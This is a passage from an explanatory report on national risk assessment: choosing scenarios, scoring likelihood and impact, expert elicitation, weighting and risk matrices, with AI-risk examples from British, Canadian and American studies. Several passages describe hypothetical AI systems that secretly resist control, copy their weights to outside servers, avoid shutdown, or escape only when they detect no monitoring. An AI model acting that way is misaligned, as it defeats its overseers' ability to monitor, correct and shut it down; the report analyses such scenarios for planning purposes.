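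Extra variants take time to write and score, and planners would learn nothing new from most of them. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* sensibly recommends developing a variant only if planners expect it to reveal something different about the capabilities required. By this rule, a ten-day water failure isn't worth adding when there is already a nine-day one, but the two-day and six-week failures are.

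### Fifteen American scenarios, twelve of them attacks

Even if every scenario is sound, the set may be lopsided. The US National Planning Scenarios are the best-known example. The Department of Homeland Security wanted a small number of credible events that would cover the range of demands on the country. Twelve of its fifteen scenarios were terrorist attacks, among them a nuclear bomb, anthrax, plague, nerve gas, contaminated food and a cyber-attack. The other three were pandemic influenza, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. No scenario started with a wildfire or an accidental power cut.

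Because the department derived its Target Capabilities List from these events, the choice of events affected what it expected of states and cities. Evidence from the time only partly supports Mengesha and colleagues' view that the list was skewed towards terrorism. In July 2005, GAO found that most preparedness capabilities apply to every kind of emergency, though preventing terrorist attacks requires some unique ones. Responding to an explosion at a chlorine tank requires much the same ambulances and protective suits whether a bomb or a faulty valve caused it. GAO also judged that each of the department's three main policy initiatives supported an all-hazards approach.

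The bias was clearer in federal funding and the department's priorities. GAO found that federal funding for emergency services emphasised terrorism, although they could also spend it on other hazards. President Bush had ordered an all-hazards approach in 2003. According to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), the department agreed to move its focus from preventing attacks to preparing for all hazards only in 2005, after complaints from emergency services. Hurricane Katrina struck the same year. Nobody has shown how much difference a better scenario list would have made to the poor response.

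The number of scenarios of each type is a crude measure of skew. If twelve attack scenarios all require the same hospital beds, those after the first add little to the list of capabilities. Omitting an event can distort the list more, because the capabilities it would require may be missing from the list altogether.

Under *Title 6, §745* of the US Code, planning scenarios should reflect the relative risk of all hazards, and officials should use only as many as they need to define the tasks and levels of capability.

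For its 2019 national assessment, FEMA (2020) started with 59 threats and hazards from government plans and academic studies. With the help of experts, it selected the nine scenarios, both natural and human-caused, that would most challenge the country's capabilities. It assumed the country would be responding to other disasters at the same time. It also developed 29 standardised impacts so planners could compare the demands of different events. Choosing scenarios by how much they challenge capabilities is a better starting point for a capability list than ranking them by likelihood. But it can neglect events such as moderate annual floods, which may do more harm in total even though they are never the greatest challenge.

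### Building a set from axes

When experts select scenarios, they tend to pick events they already have in mind. Morphological analysis is a more systematic alternative. Analysts choose the features that matter most, called axes, and give each one a few possible values. They then list every combination, drop those whose values cannot occur together, and choose from the rest. Mengesha and colleagues also sample their AI crises from a set of axes.

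For a failure of the water supply, the analysts might choose these three axes:

- cause: a river flood or a cyber-attack
- warning: none or several days
- duration: two days, nine days or six weeks

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. A large river usually takes days to rise, so the analysts drop the three combinations of a flood with no warning. They also drop the two-day flood with warning, because they assume a flooded pumping station takes longer to repair. That leaves eight combinations, six with an attack and two with a flood. Three of the attacks come with several days' warning, a possibility a writer might not have thought of. For example, criminals might announce a ransom deadline. Before that deadline, the company would need staff who can run the pumps by hand and someone with the authority to decide whether to pay.

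The method misses anything the axes leave out. None of these eight scenarios includes a simultaneous power cut, because the analysts had no axis for electricity. A grid can look impressive even if its axes are badly chosen. Analysts must use judgement both to choose the axes and to select the final scenarios from the grid.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds on an exercise of this kind. In 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties about AI, each with two extreme outcomes for 2030. It removed the implausible and incoherent combinations from the 32 possible ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

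In the June 2026 edition, the office kept broadly the same uncertainties but separated job losses from AI adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. It also rewrote all the scenarios and added one with new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. There are now six axes, each with a five-point scale. This gives 15,625 possible combinations, but analysts who compare values two at a time would have only 375 pairs to check.

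Other groups have divided up the same future differently. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, places its five AI scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. It acknowledges that neither axis is precisely defined. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios for how AI progress might continue or slow down. CIGI uses three axes: the growth of AI capabilities, whether people can control the systems, and the number of leading developers. There is no neutral way to decide which division is right. A planner worried about loss of control will want a separate axis for it, while an employment ministry will care more about jobs.

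### Five worlds for British policymakers

The American nuclear scenario and the British AI scenarios have different purposes. The American one is a planning scenario, which describes an event in enough detail to work out the response. It specifies a 10-kiloton bomb, which helps planners estimate how many people would need treatment or shelter. The British ones are exploratory scenarios, each of which describes a possible world where many different events could happen. Officials use them to check whether their policies would still work in those worlds.

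The Government Office for Science wrote exploratory scenarios and scored each one from 1 to 5 on the six axes, where 1 and 5 are the plausible extremes for 2030. Even a score of 1 for AI capability therefore means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A high score for access means many competing developers and widely available models, and a high score for security means controllable AI with less misuse.

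| World in 2030 | AI capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn: progress slows, and defences contain most harm | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier: progress slows, but powerful open models spread and attackers gain the advantage | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth: AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
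| Transformation Economy: AI of similar ability replaces many workers, and two American companies dominate | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at almost everything and secretly resists control | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The worlds illustrate how danger can depend on more than how capable AI becomes. Open Frontier has the same low score for AI capability as Slow Burn, but criminals and hostile states launch frequent cyber-attacks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and avoid being shut down. A department that prepares only for superhuman AI would not be ready for these events.

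Take-Off is the only world in the set with the highest AI capability, and it also has the lowest security. Officials therefore cannot use the set to examine a world in which a government or company has superhuman AI under control and uses it to dominate everyone else. The security axis also combines loss of control with malicious use. In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally do what their operators intend but serious misuse continues, and the world gets a single security score of 4. That score is of little use to a planner, because stopping an AI system that its operators cannot control requires different capabilities from stopping a criminal who uses one that works as intended.

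For capability planning, the biggest omission is an event described in specific detail. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI system tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server. A planner would need to know where the server is, how many copies exist, who discovered them and how long the system takes to start working again. Officials would need those details before they could ask whether anyone in Britain could find the server and order its owner to switch it off.

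The Government Office for Science also leaves out likelihoods and any new UK government policy response, so that departments can test a range of policies against each world. But planners cannot identify a capability gap until they add a specific event and the government's existing arrangements to a world. The office encourages policy teams to develop more specific stories for their own fields. Until they do, a department can use the worlds to question its strategy but not to decide how many specialists to hire.

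### CIGI's more extreme set

The scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* come from a workshop that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The three axes produced 30 combinations, from which CIGI selected five for 2030:

- AI Stall: AI is barely more capable than in 2026, but it is more reliable and far more widely used, including by criminals.
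- Precarious Precipice: AI outperforms people at many tasks, and a sudden leap could come at any time. Countries risk falling behind if they adopt it slowly and losing control of important systems if they adopt it fast.
- Hypercompetition: several companies or states each control a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at most or all cognitive tasks, and may go to war.
- Hyperpower: one company or state controls the only superintelligence and could use it to establish a tyranny.
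- Rogue ASI: nobody can control the superintelligence, and it may destroy humanity.

CIGI's Hypercompetition and Hyperpower scenarios cover what the British set leaves out. CIGI thinks people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence by 2030, but it included these scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them. It mostly chose extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. It also skipped AI at roughly human level because it expects superintelligence to follow almost immediately. That forecast is disputed, and skipping this stage leaves out a period when governments might still have time to act.

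Three of the five scenarios therefore involve superintelligence. This is reasonable for a workshop meant to broaden officials' thinking. But a government that derived its whole list of capabilities from these scenarios could repeat the American mistake, with superintelligence in place of terrorism.

CIGI goes further than the British office by listing policy responses. It calls some of them "no regrets" because they would help in most of its scenarios. These include better protection against cyber-attacks, monitoring of AI incidents, and physical stores of knowledge in case the internet has to be shut down. It calls others, such as an international ability to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, "necessary bets" because they are meant for a particular scenario. CIGI argues that governments may need to carry out both groups as soon as possible, rather than only preparing the second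 as would be usual, because the stakes are so high and there may be little warning.

The argument for early preparation is strong, but a government couldn't simply adopt all of CIGI's recommendations. CIGI recommends removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption for AI Stall, and international limits on overall adoption, if they prove necessary, for Precarious Precipice. A cabinet would have to choose between these, or at least decide when to switch, and the scenarios have no likelihoods attached to guide that decision.

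The responses also need much more detail before anyone could plan from them. CIGI suggests containing a rogue system at an early stage by isolating or destroying its data centre and, if necessary, shutting down the internet and much of the world's computing. A planner would want to know how many hours there are to act, who can give the order, and how long hospitals, banks and water companies would have to manage without their networks. If the scenario specified a three-week outage, for example, a water company could work out how many people it would need to run its pumps by hand.

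## How are likelihood and impact put into numbers?

Once a scenario is complete, assessors estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Where they lack long records, they have to turn judgements into numbers, and the rules they follow can move a risk far up or down the ranking.

### Five classes of likelihood

In the Netherlands, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* sorts scenarios into five classes by their chance of happening within five years. The UK Government's 2026 register also uses five classes, based on the chance of a hazard happening within five years or a threat within two.

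| Dutch class | Chance | British score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, highly unlikely | below 0.05% | 1 | below 0.2% |
| B, unlikely | 0.05–0.5% | 2 | 0.2–1% |
| C, likely to a certain extent | 0.5–5% | 3 | 1–5% |
| D, likely | 5–50% | 4 | 5–25% |
| E, highly likely | 50–100% | 5 | above 25% |

Most of the Dutch classes span a factor of ten, which suits weak evidence. An assessor who can't choose between 1 and 3 per cent can still put the event in class C with some confidence. Where the data are better, assessors can divide a class into low, middle and high, so that 3 per cent becomes "C-high". The verbal labels are less helpful, because an event with a 6 per cent chance counts as "likely", and a minister who read only that word would probably imagine a much higher number.

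The top British likelihood class starts at only 25 per cent because all the risks in the national assessment are relatively unlikely, according to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*. The score is the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once. For example, the 2026 register gives a 5 to 25 per cent chance of a severe pandemic from an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill. The chance of a milder pandemic must be higher.

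The UK government used to assess both hazards and threats over two years. For the 2023 register, it lengthened the period for hazards to five years because it thought it could assess them with confidence over that time, but it kept two years for threats. *UK risk register digest*, a commentary in the trade magazine Professional Security, called two years too short.

The different periods also make the British scores harder to compare than they look. Suppose a cyber-attack has a 4 per cent chance over two years, which gives it a score of 3. If its yearly chance stays the same, its chance over five years is almost 10 per cent, and a flood with that chance would score 4. The government says it uses one scale so that readers can compare threats and hazards directly, but readers must first convert the numbers to the same period. The Dutch avoid this problem by using five years for both, but they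 then have to guess what hostile groups will be doing five years from now.

### Accidents, attacks and gradual harm

The Dutch have separate procedures for hazards and threats. For an accident or natural disaster, assessors collect statistics and past cases, check how much circumstances have changed since then, and choose a percentage class.

For an attack, assessors first ask whether anyone is likely to try it, given the intentions and capability of the groups involved. They choose a class using descriptions instead of percentages. Class A means they have no concrete indications of an attack and can't conceive of it happening, while class C means they have no indications but find it conceivable. Class D requires some indications, and class E concrete ones. They then ask whether the attack would succeed, and raise the class by one if the target has little or no protection or lower it by one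 if it is well protected.

The invented attack that leaves 200,000 homes without water for nine days starts in class C if the intelligence service knows of no gang planning such an attack but assessors find it conceivable. If the water company has taken no protective measures, the attack moves to D. A reader who applies the percentages for accidents will think the attack has become about ten times as likely. But the rule moves it up one class whether poor protection doubles the attackers' chance of success or multiplies it by fifty.

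The descriptions also partly measure what the intelligence service has noticed rather than how likely an attack is, so a careful group that leaves no traces will score lower than a careless one with the same plans. This is hard to avoid because assessors have little other evidence. As a result, a D for an attack means something different from a D for a flood, even though both appear at the same height in the risk diagram.

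Assessors treat a gradual process as a hazard or a threat, depending on which it resembles more. They use the hazard procedure for extreme heat and drought or the spread of Lyme disease, and the threat procedure for a country deliberately exploiting a shortage of raw materials that it produces. Gradual disempowerment by AI, in which people slowly lose economic and political influence, would probably go through the hazard procedure because it could happen without anyone intending it. Assessors would then need to give a percentage likelihood for something with no past cases.

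### Counting deaths and judging other harm

Dutch analysts score each scenario's impact separately on ten criteria, which are spread over the country's five vital interests. Some of these scores rest on counting and others on judgement. A severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference because it covers both deaths and damage to democracy.

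| Level | Physical harm | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | At most minor violations, such as slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | Institutions break down and an authoritarian government takes over |
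| Catastrophic | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes permanent |

If a scenario involves 300 deaths, two assessors must both rate its impact "severe". They may disagree about whether 300 is realistic, but evidence from similar events can help settle that. Impact on democracy has no unit to count. Two assessors can agree on every fact about a law that closes polling stations and still rate it two levels apart, because one regards it as a slight irregularity and the other as systematic voter suppression.

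Matching the two columns is even harder. On this scale, a country losing its democracy can score the same as an accident that kills 300 people. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. A national government would also need a different scale, because the end of its own democracy would be about the worst political outcome it could assess.

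The Dutch criterion for public fear and anger shows how assessors can make such judgements more consistent. They grade nine indicators as absent, limited, average or substantial, in three groups:

- how people see the event: whether it is unfamiliar, uncertain, unnatural or disproportionate
- what people expected: whether they blame someone, lose trust in the government or companies, or lose trust in the emergency services
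- what people can do: whether they know how to act and can look after themselves

A group counts as significant if at least one of its indicators is substantial. It also counts if at least half of its indicators are limited or average and at least one is average.

Suppose the assessors of the water attack grade "unnatural" as substantial, because criminals caused the failure on purpose. They expect average blame, a limited loss of trust in the water company and no loss of trust in the emergency services. Residents are slightly unsure what to do, so both indicators in the last group are limited. These grades make the first two groups significant, but not the third. The overall grade is therefore average. It can't be low because some indicators are above limited, and it can't be high because that would need a substantial indicator in both significant groups.

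The assessors then adjust the grade for scale if the fear affects fewer than 10,000 people for a week at most, or more than a million people in two or more large cities for at least a week. Neither condition applies when 200,000 homes in one city lose water, so the grade stays the same. Rating the blame as "average" is still a matter of opinion, but another group can see which opinion produced the result and challenge it.

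British assessors look at seven kinds of impact, and the most severe consequences determine a risk's overall score from 1 to 5. In 2026 the UK Government raised its score for failure of the water supply to 5, "catastrophic", after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than expected. In the published matrix, this risk now shares a cell with a pandemic that makes half the population ill. The top class has no upper limit, so the matrix can't show which of the two would be worse.

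### Best, low and high estimates

The Dutch give each score a best, a low and a high estimate. To estimate likelihood, the working group first collects the evidence, and then each member chooses a class alone. The members explain their choices at a meeting and then choose again. The most common class in the second round becomes the best estimate, and the lowest and highest classes that anyone chose become the low and high estimates.

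For example, if one of seven experts chooses B, four choose C and two choose D, the best estimate is C, with a range from B to D. That range runs from 0.05 to 50 per cent, a factor of a thousand, so a minister who saw only the best estimate would not know how uncertain it was.

The range mainly shows how much the experts disagree. Seven experts with the same training might all choose C and all be wrong, and the scenario would then look more certain than one assessed by a more varied group. The working group therefore meets again to discuss whether the range fairly represents the uncertainty. It can adjust the range if not, and it has to write down its reasons. The best estimate can hide disagreement. If four experts choose C and three choose E, the best estimate is C, although the other three think the event is at least ten times as likely.

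### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Unlike the Dutch, who keep likelihood and impact apart, several American methods for protecting infrastructure from terrorists calculate a single number, using this formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the simplest version, "threat" means the number of attempted attacks per year, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Suppose criminals try to attack a waterworks once every ten years on average, three in ten attempts succeed, and a successful one costs €5 billion:

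0.1 × 0.3 × €5 billion = €150 million a year

If better security halves the vulnerability to 0.15, the expected loss falls to €75 million. By this calculation, the government should be willing to pay up to €75 million a year for the improvement.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argues that methods based on this formula can lead governments to spend money badly. He discusses examples from a framework that the US Department of Homeland Security used for critical infrastructure. Unlike floods, terrorists and criminals can choose another target when one becomes harder to attack.

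Suppose losing a second waterworks would also cost €5 billion, and its vulnerability is 0.28. The criminals slightly prefer the first one, but they attack the second once the government has protected the first. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.28 × €5 billion, or €140 million a year, so the government has reduced it by €10 million a year instead of €75 million. All of that reduction came from lowering the first waterworks' vulnerability from 0.30 to 0.28, and further spending there achieved nothing because the criminals switched to the second.

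Cox and his colleagues suggest using two-level models, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender works out how an attacker would best respond to each possible set of defences, then picks the set for which that response does the least damage. This is a simple use of game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In the example, suppose the same money could reduce vulnerability by a total of 0.15 across the two sites. A defender who expects the criminals to move would bring vulnerability at both sites down to 0.215. The expected loss would then be €107.5 million, so the government would save €42.5 million a year.

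The formula can also go wrong when its factors depend on each other. Suppose the first waterworks has a vulnerability of 0.1 for half the year and 0.5 for the other half, when it is short of staff. The average is still 0.3, so the formula still gives €150 million. But if the criminals know about the shortage and attack only during those months, every attempt has a 0.5 chance of success and the expected loss is €250 million. The formula would wrongly rank this waterworks as less urgent than one with a constant vulnerability of 0.4 and an expected loss of €200 million.

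One reply to these criticisms is that invented examples with two targets don't prove that anyone can use game theory on thousands of real targets. This is partly fair. A single counterexample is enough to show that the formula can give the wrong ranking, but it doesn't supply a practical replacement. The two-level models also require assumptions about what attackers want and how much they know about the defences. A group with a grudge against one company might not switch to another target, so the original saving of €75 million would be right.

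Another response is to keep the three factors but estimate them more carefully. In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) propose doing this in five phases. Analysts use a site's features to list the plausible ways to attack it, then assess the consequences, the vulnerability and the likelihood of each attack, and finally compare the costs and benefits of possible measures. This is more thorough than guessing an average for each factor, but analysts still need to estimate the threat again for each proposed measure to avoid repeating the same mistake in a more detailed analysis.

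The two-level approach seems better when attackers can easily switch targets and the government is deciding how to divide its budget. For a first look at a single site, the simple formula is probably good enough, as long as nobody treats the €150 million figure as a measurement.

### Does the formula fit AI?

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, applies the formula to advanced AI in *Converging Risks* (2026), which it produced with funding from the Future of Life Institute. The federation cites Cox and calls the formula "a heuristic, and not a literal equation", so it gives no numbers and uses the three factors to look for places where a government could act. Polio vaccination, for instance, greatly reduced people's vulnerability without eliminating the virus.

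The federation argues that AI can increase all three factors at once. At the waterworks, criminals could use AI to find flaws in the control software. The company might install AI tools that its staff don't fully understand, which would add new weak points. A failure could also spread before anyone had time to react. Suppose, using invented figures, that attempted attacks double to 0.2 a year, the chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.45, and the damage rises from €5 billion to €6 billion. The expected loss rises from €150 million to €540 million a year, although no single factor has more than doubled. An assessor who counted only the increase in attempted attacks would estimate the loss at €300 million a year.

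This works reasonably well when people are the attackers, but much less well when the AI system itself is the source of the harm. The Federation of American Scientists says the distinction between threat and vulnerability may then blur, because poor oversight can turn a powerful system into a threat. Better monitoring by a developer, for example, may reduce both how often the system tries to escape and the chance that an attempt succeeds. An assessor who changed only the vulnerability figure would underestimate the benefit.

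The problem of factors that depend on each other could also be much worse for AI. The federation notes that some models can recognise when someone is testing them. A system that tried to escape only when it detected no monitoring would be like the criminals who wait for the waterworks to be short of staff. Assessors could learn very little about the risk from the average quality of the monitoring.

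In other cases there may be no single attacker. Several AI systems that each work as intended can interact in ways that cause harm, as automated trading systems have done in financial markets. The federation draws on "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other too quickly for operators to step in. Counting attempted attacks per year doesn't make sense for accidents of this kind.

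Assessors would do better to break a loss-of-control scenario into steps. They could estimate the chance that a system tries to copy itself to outside servers, the chance that its developer fails to notice if it does, and the chance that nobody can shut the copies down if the developer fails to notice. They would still multiply the estimates, but each one would take the previous step into account. A planner could also see which step a new capability would improve. The numbers would still have to come from experts, because this method doesn't provide data.

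### Asking experts in a structured way

Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for getting numerical estimates from experts. Organisers define the question exactly, collect separate answers with reasons, and combine the answers by a rule they chose beforehand. This is meant to avoid a problem that can arise when a ministry invites experts to a meeting and asks for a number: the most senior person may speak first and the others may agree.

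In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round they see how the others answered and why, and they can change their own estimates. According to Saeri and colleagues, anonymity makes experts less likely to follow the group or defer to a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons removes disagreements that arose only because people understood a definition differently. The Dutch scoring procedure also has two rounds, but its members explain their scores face to face. This lets them question each other directly, but status can still influence the second round.

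Neither procedure can make up for missing evidence. If all the experts lack evidence, another round may bring their answers closer together without making them more accurate.

### What 272 experts said about AI

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study of AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 types of risk over five years, but each expert rated severity only for the types they said they knew about. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

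For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of severity in the table above. For example, an expert could give 50 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic". This shows how much weight the expert gives to the worst outcomes, which choosing one level would not. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts.

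These are the average estimates of the chance of a catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity without further measures. The study's text gives no estimate for false information if further measures are taken.

| Risk | No further measures | 95% interval for the average | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
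| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | – |

Without further measures, the average was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With measures, it was still at least 5 per cent for all of them.

"Catastrophic" covers very different events in these estimates. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would financial losses of more than $100 billion. One expert expected that harm from biased AI decisions would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, which would reach the financial threshold in five years without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. The experts' 21 per cent estimate for weapons and cyber-attacks is therefore the chance of any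 catastrophic outcome, not specifically of a million deaths.

The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, but they are a poor guide to how much the experts disagreed. Five experts average 20 per cent if they all answer 20, but also if four answer 2.5 and one answers 90. A government might respond to the first case with a moderate programme, but in the second it should start by finding out why one expert is so alarmed. According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and concentration of power, than about those with one, such as cybercrime.

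The choice of experts may have pushed the estimates up. Many had volunteered or been recommended by colleagues, and people who worry about AI are probably more willing to complete three rounds of questions about its dangers. Each rated the areas they specialised in, where they may worry most. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than forecasters with a good track record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they set a far higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the people and how much from the definition.

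The categories also overlap. If a developer in a hurry releases an unsafe model and criminals use it to shut down a power grid, the disaster could be counted under competition, dangerous capabilities or cyber-attacks. The percentages therefore can't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues did not estimate. Some categories, such as competition between developers, are conditions that make several disasters more likely rather than events, and a Dutch assessor would ask which disaster the percentage refers to.

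The study is most useful for showing that many specialists take severe AI harm within five years seriously, and for recording their reasons. It helps much less with setting priorities. Without further measures, all five risks in the table fall into British class 4 and Dutch class D, so likelihood wouldn't separate them in a national register. Their order would depend on the impact scores and on how the government combined them.

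## How are scores weighted and combined, and does it change the ranking?

A scenario with ten separate impact scores has no place in a ranking until someone decides how much each score counts. That decision can reverse the order of two scenarios even if everyone agrees about what would happen in both. Weights can enter an assessment in three places:

- Impact criteria: how much deaths count compared with economic damage or harm to democracy.
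- Scenarios: how much one event counts compared with another when planners add up results across a whole set.
- Experts: how much each person's estimate counts towards the group's.

### From letters to a total

Under *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, the 2012 Dutch manual, experts give each scenario a letter from A to E on ten impact criteria. Analysts then turn the letters into numbers. One E is worth three Ds, one D is worth three Cs, and so on, so if A is 1, the values are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. The analysts multiply each value by the weight of its criterion and add the results. Normally every criterion has the same weight, a tenth of the total. (The Dutch analysts' network has since published a newer guide, ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), so some details may have changed.)

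In an invented example with three criteria, a flood scores D for deaths, D for cost and A for harm to democracy. A hostile state's use of AI to impersonate candidates and officials during an election scores A, B and E. With equal weights, the flood averages (27 + 27 + 1) ÷ 3 = 18.3 and the election interference averages (1 + 3 + 81) ÷ 3 = 28.3, so the election interference ranks higher. The order can change if analysts use other weights or other values for the letters.

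| Values of A to E | Weights for deaths, cost, democracy | Flood | Election interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | equal | 18.3 | **28.3** |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | **21.8** | 17.6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | equal | **3.0** | 2.7 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | equal | 667 | **3,337** |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 800 | **2,004** |

Two ministers can weight the criteria differently and reach different rankings without either being wrong. Under the standard Dutch values, the flood ranks first if deaths get half the weight, but the interference ranks first if all the criteria are weighted equally. If deaths and cost share the remaining weight equally, the interference ranks first once democracy gets more than about 24 per cent.

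The conversion from letters to numbers matters as much as the weights. On a scale from 1 to 5, an E is worth one point more than a D, so two Ds outweigh one E. If each letter is instead worth ten times the one below it, the single E outweighs both Ds, and the interference stays first even when deaths get half the weight.

The Dutch values also give each death less weight in very large disasters. A D for deaths means 1,000 to 10,000 people die within a year, and an E means more than 10,000. Each class covers ten times as many deaths as the one below but is worth only three times as much, so one disaster with 20,000 deaths counts the same as three with 2,000 each. The cost classes also rise tenfold, and the boundary at 1,000 deaths lines up with the one at €5 billion. With equal weights, analysts in effect treat one death as equivalent to roughly €5 million in costs.

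### Testing the weights

The Dutch manual treats equal weights and the factor of three as choices that analysts should test. In a sensitivity analysis, they recalculate the totals with:

- the low and high estimates for each score
- four alternative sets of weights, called weighting profiles
- equal weights for the five vital interests instead of the ten criteria
- values that rise in equal steps, and values that rise tenfold

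If a scenario stays near the top every time, ministers can be fairly confident that its place doesn't depend on one disputed choice.

Weighting the interests equally is different from weighting the criteria equally, because some interests have more criteria than others. Physical safety has three and the economy has one, so switching from equal criteria to equal interests raises cost from 10 to 20 per cent of the total and lowers deaths and democracy from 10 to 6.7 per cent each. Suppose the flood and the election interference score nothing on the other seven criteria. The interference leads by 8.5 to 5.5 when the criteria have equal weights, but the flood leads by 7.3 to 6.1 when the interests have equal weights.

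Adding criteria also changes the weight of the existing ones. ANV's *National Risk Assessment* (2019) covers a sixth interest, the international legal order, under four headings, and has two extra criteria for territorial security. If analysts gave every criterion the same weight, the environment's share of the total would fall from a tenth to about a sixteenth, although nobody had decided that it mattered less.

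The designers of the four weighting profiles wanted them to reflect the range of values in Dutch society. *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts* (Willis, Potoglou and colleagues, 2012) examined whether they did, and how the government could find weights that represent the population. According to the Dutch manual, the research could not confirm that the profiles were valid. Analysts can still use the profiles to test whether a ranking changes with the weights, but a minister can't present any of them as the public's view.

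Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, criticises the Dutch scoring of impact as rigid and objects to forced comparisons between very different scenarios. He also warns that experts may pre-empt political decisions. The flood example supports this warning, because someone has already decided how many deaths are equivalent to damage to democracy before ministers see a single total. A sensitivity analysis helps only if ministers read it and are willing to depart from the standard weights. In a newer manual for the Dutch safety regions, NIPV's *Handleiding Regionale risico inventarisatie en analyse* (2026), assessors first describe the impact in words, including how much it could vary, and only then compare risks on several criteria through different "lenses".

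Another option is to let users set the weights themselves. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard for comparing AI models that works this way. It combines a model's safety score in tests, *s*, with its AI capability on a public index, *c*:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user sets the weight *w* between 0 and 1. Suppose one model scores 90 for safety and 60 for AI capability, and another scores 70 and 30. If *w* is 0, only safety counts and the first model leads 90 to 70. If *w* is 0.5, the second leads 70 to 60, because lower capability now also raises a model's score. Everyone can see which weight was chosen, but a company could still quote the result for whichever weight suits it.

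### What a risk matrix hides

Both axes of the Dutch risk diagram are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. A small gap near the top can represent far more harm than a wide gap near the bottom, so the manual advises readers to look at the classes instead of the exact positions. It also describes several ways ministers could use the diagram to set priorities, such as starting with scenarios that are both likely and severe, with catastrophic ones, or with likely ones that extra capabilities would easily reduce. In its 2022 assessment, the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts still presented the results in a risk matrix, then discussed them by likelihood, by impact and by both together.

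Grouping risks into classes can hide large differences between them. The Dutch classes put a 0.5 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths in the same class as an almost 5 per cent chance of almost 10,000 deaths, although the expected number of deaths is 5 in the first case and nearly 500 in the second. According to *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth.

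A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a simple one divides likelihood at 50 per cent and damage at €500 million. A risk below both lines is "low", and a risk above only one is "medium". A 65 per cent chance of losing €100 million is then medium, while a 40 per cent chance of losing €350 million is low. The expected losses are €65 million and €140 million, so the matrix ranks the smaller expected loss higher. Cox shows that when severe risks are rarer, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better results. This is a serious problem for national registers, since catastrophic floods, for example, are rarer than moderate ones.

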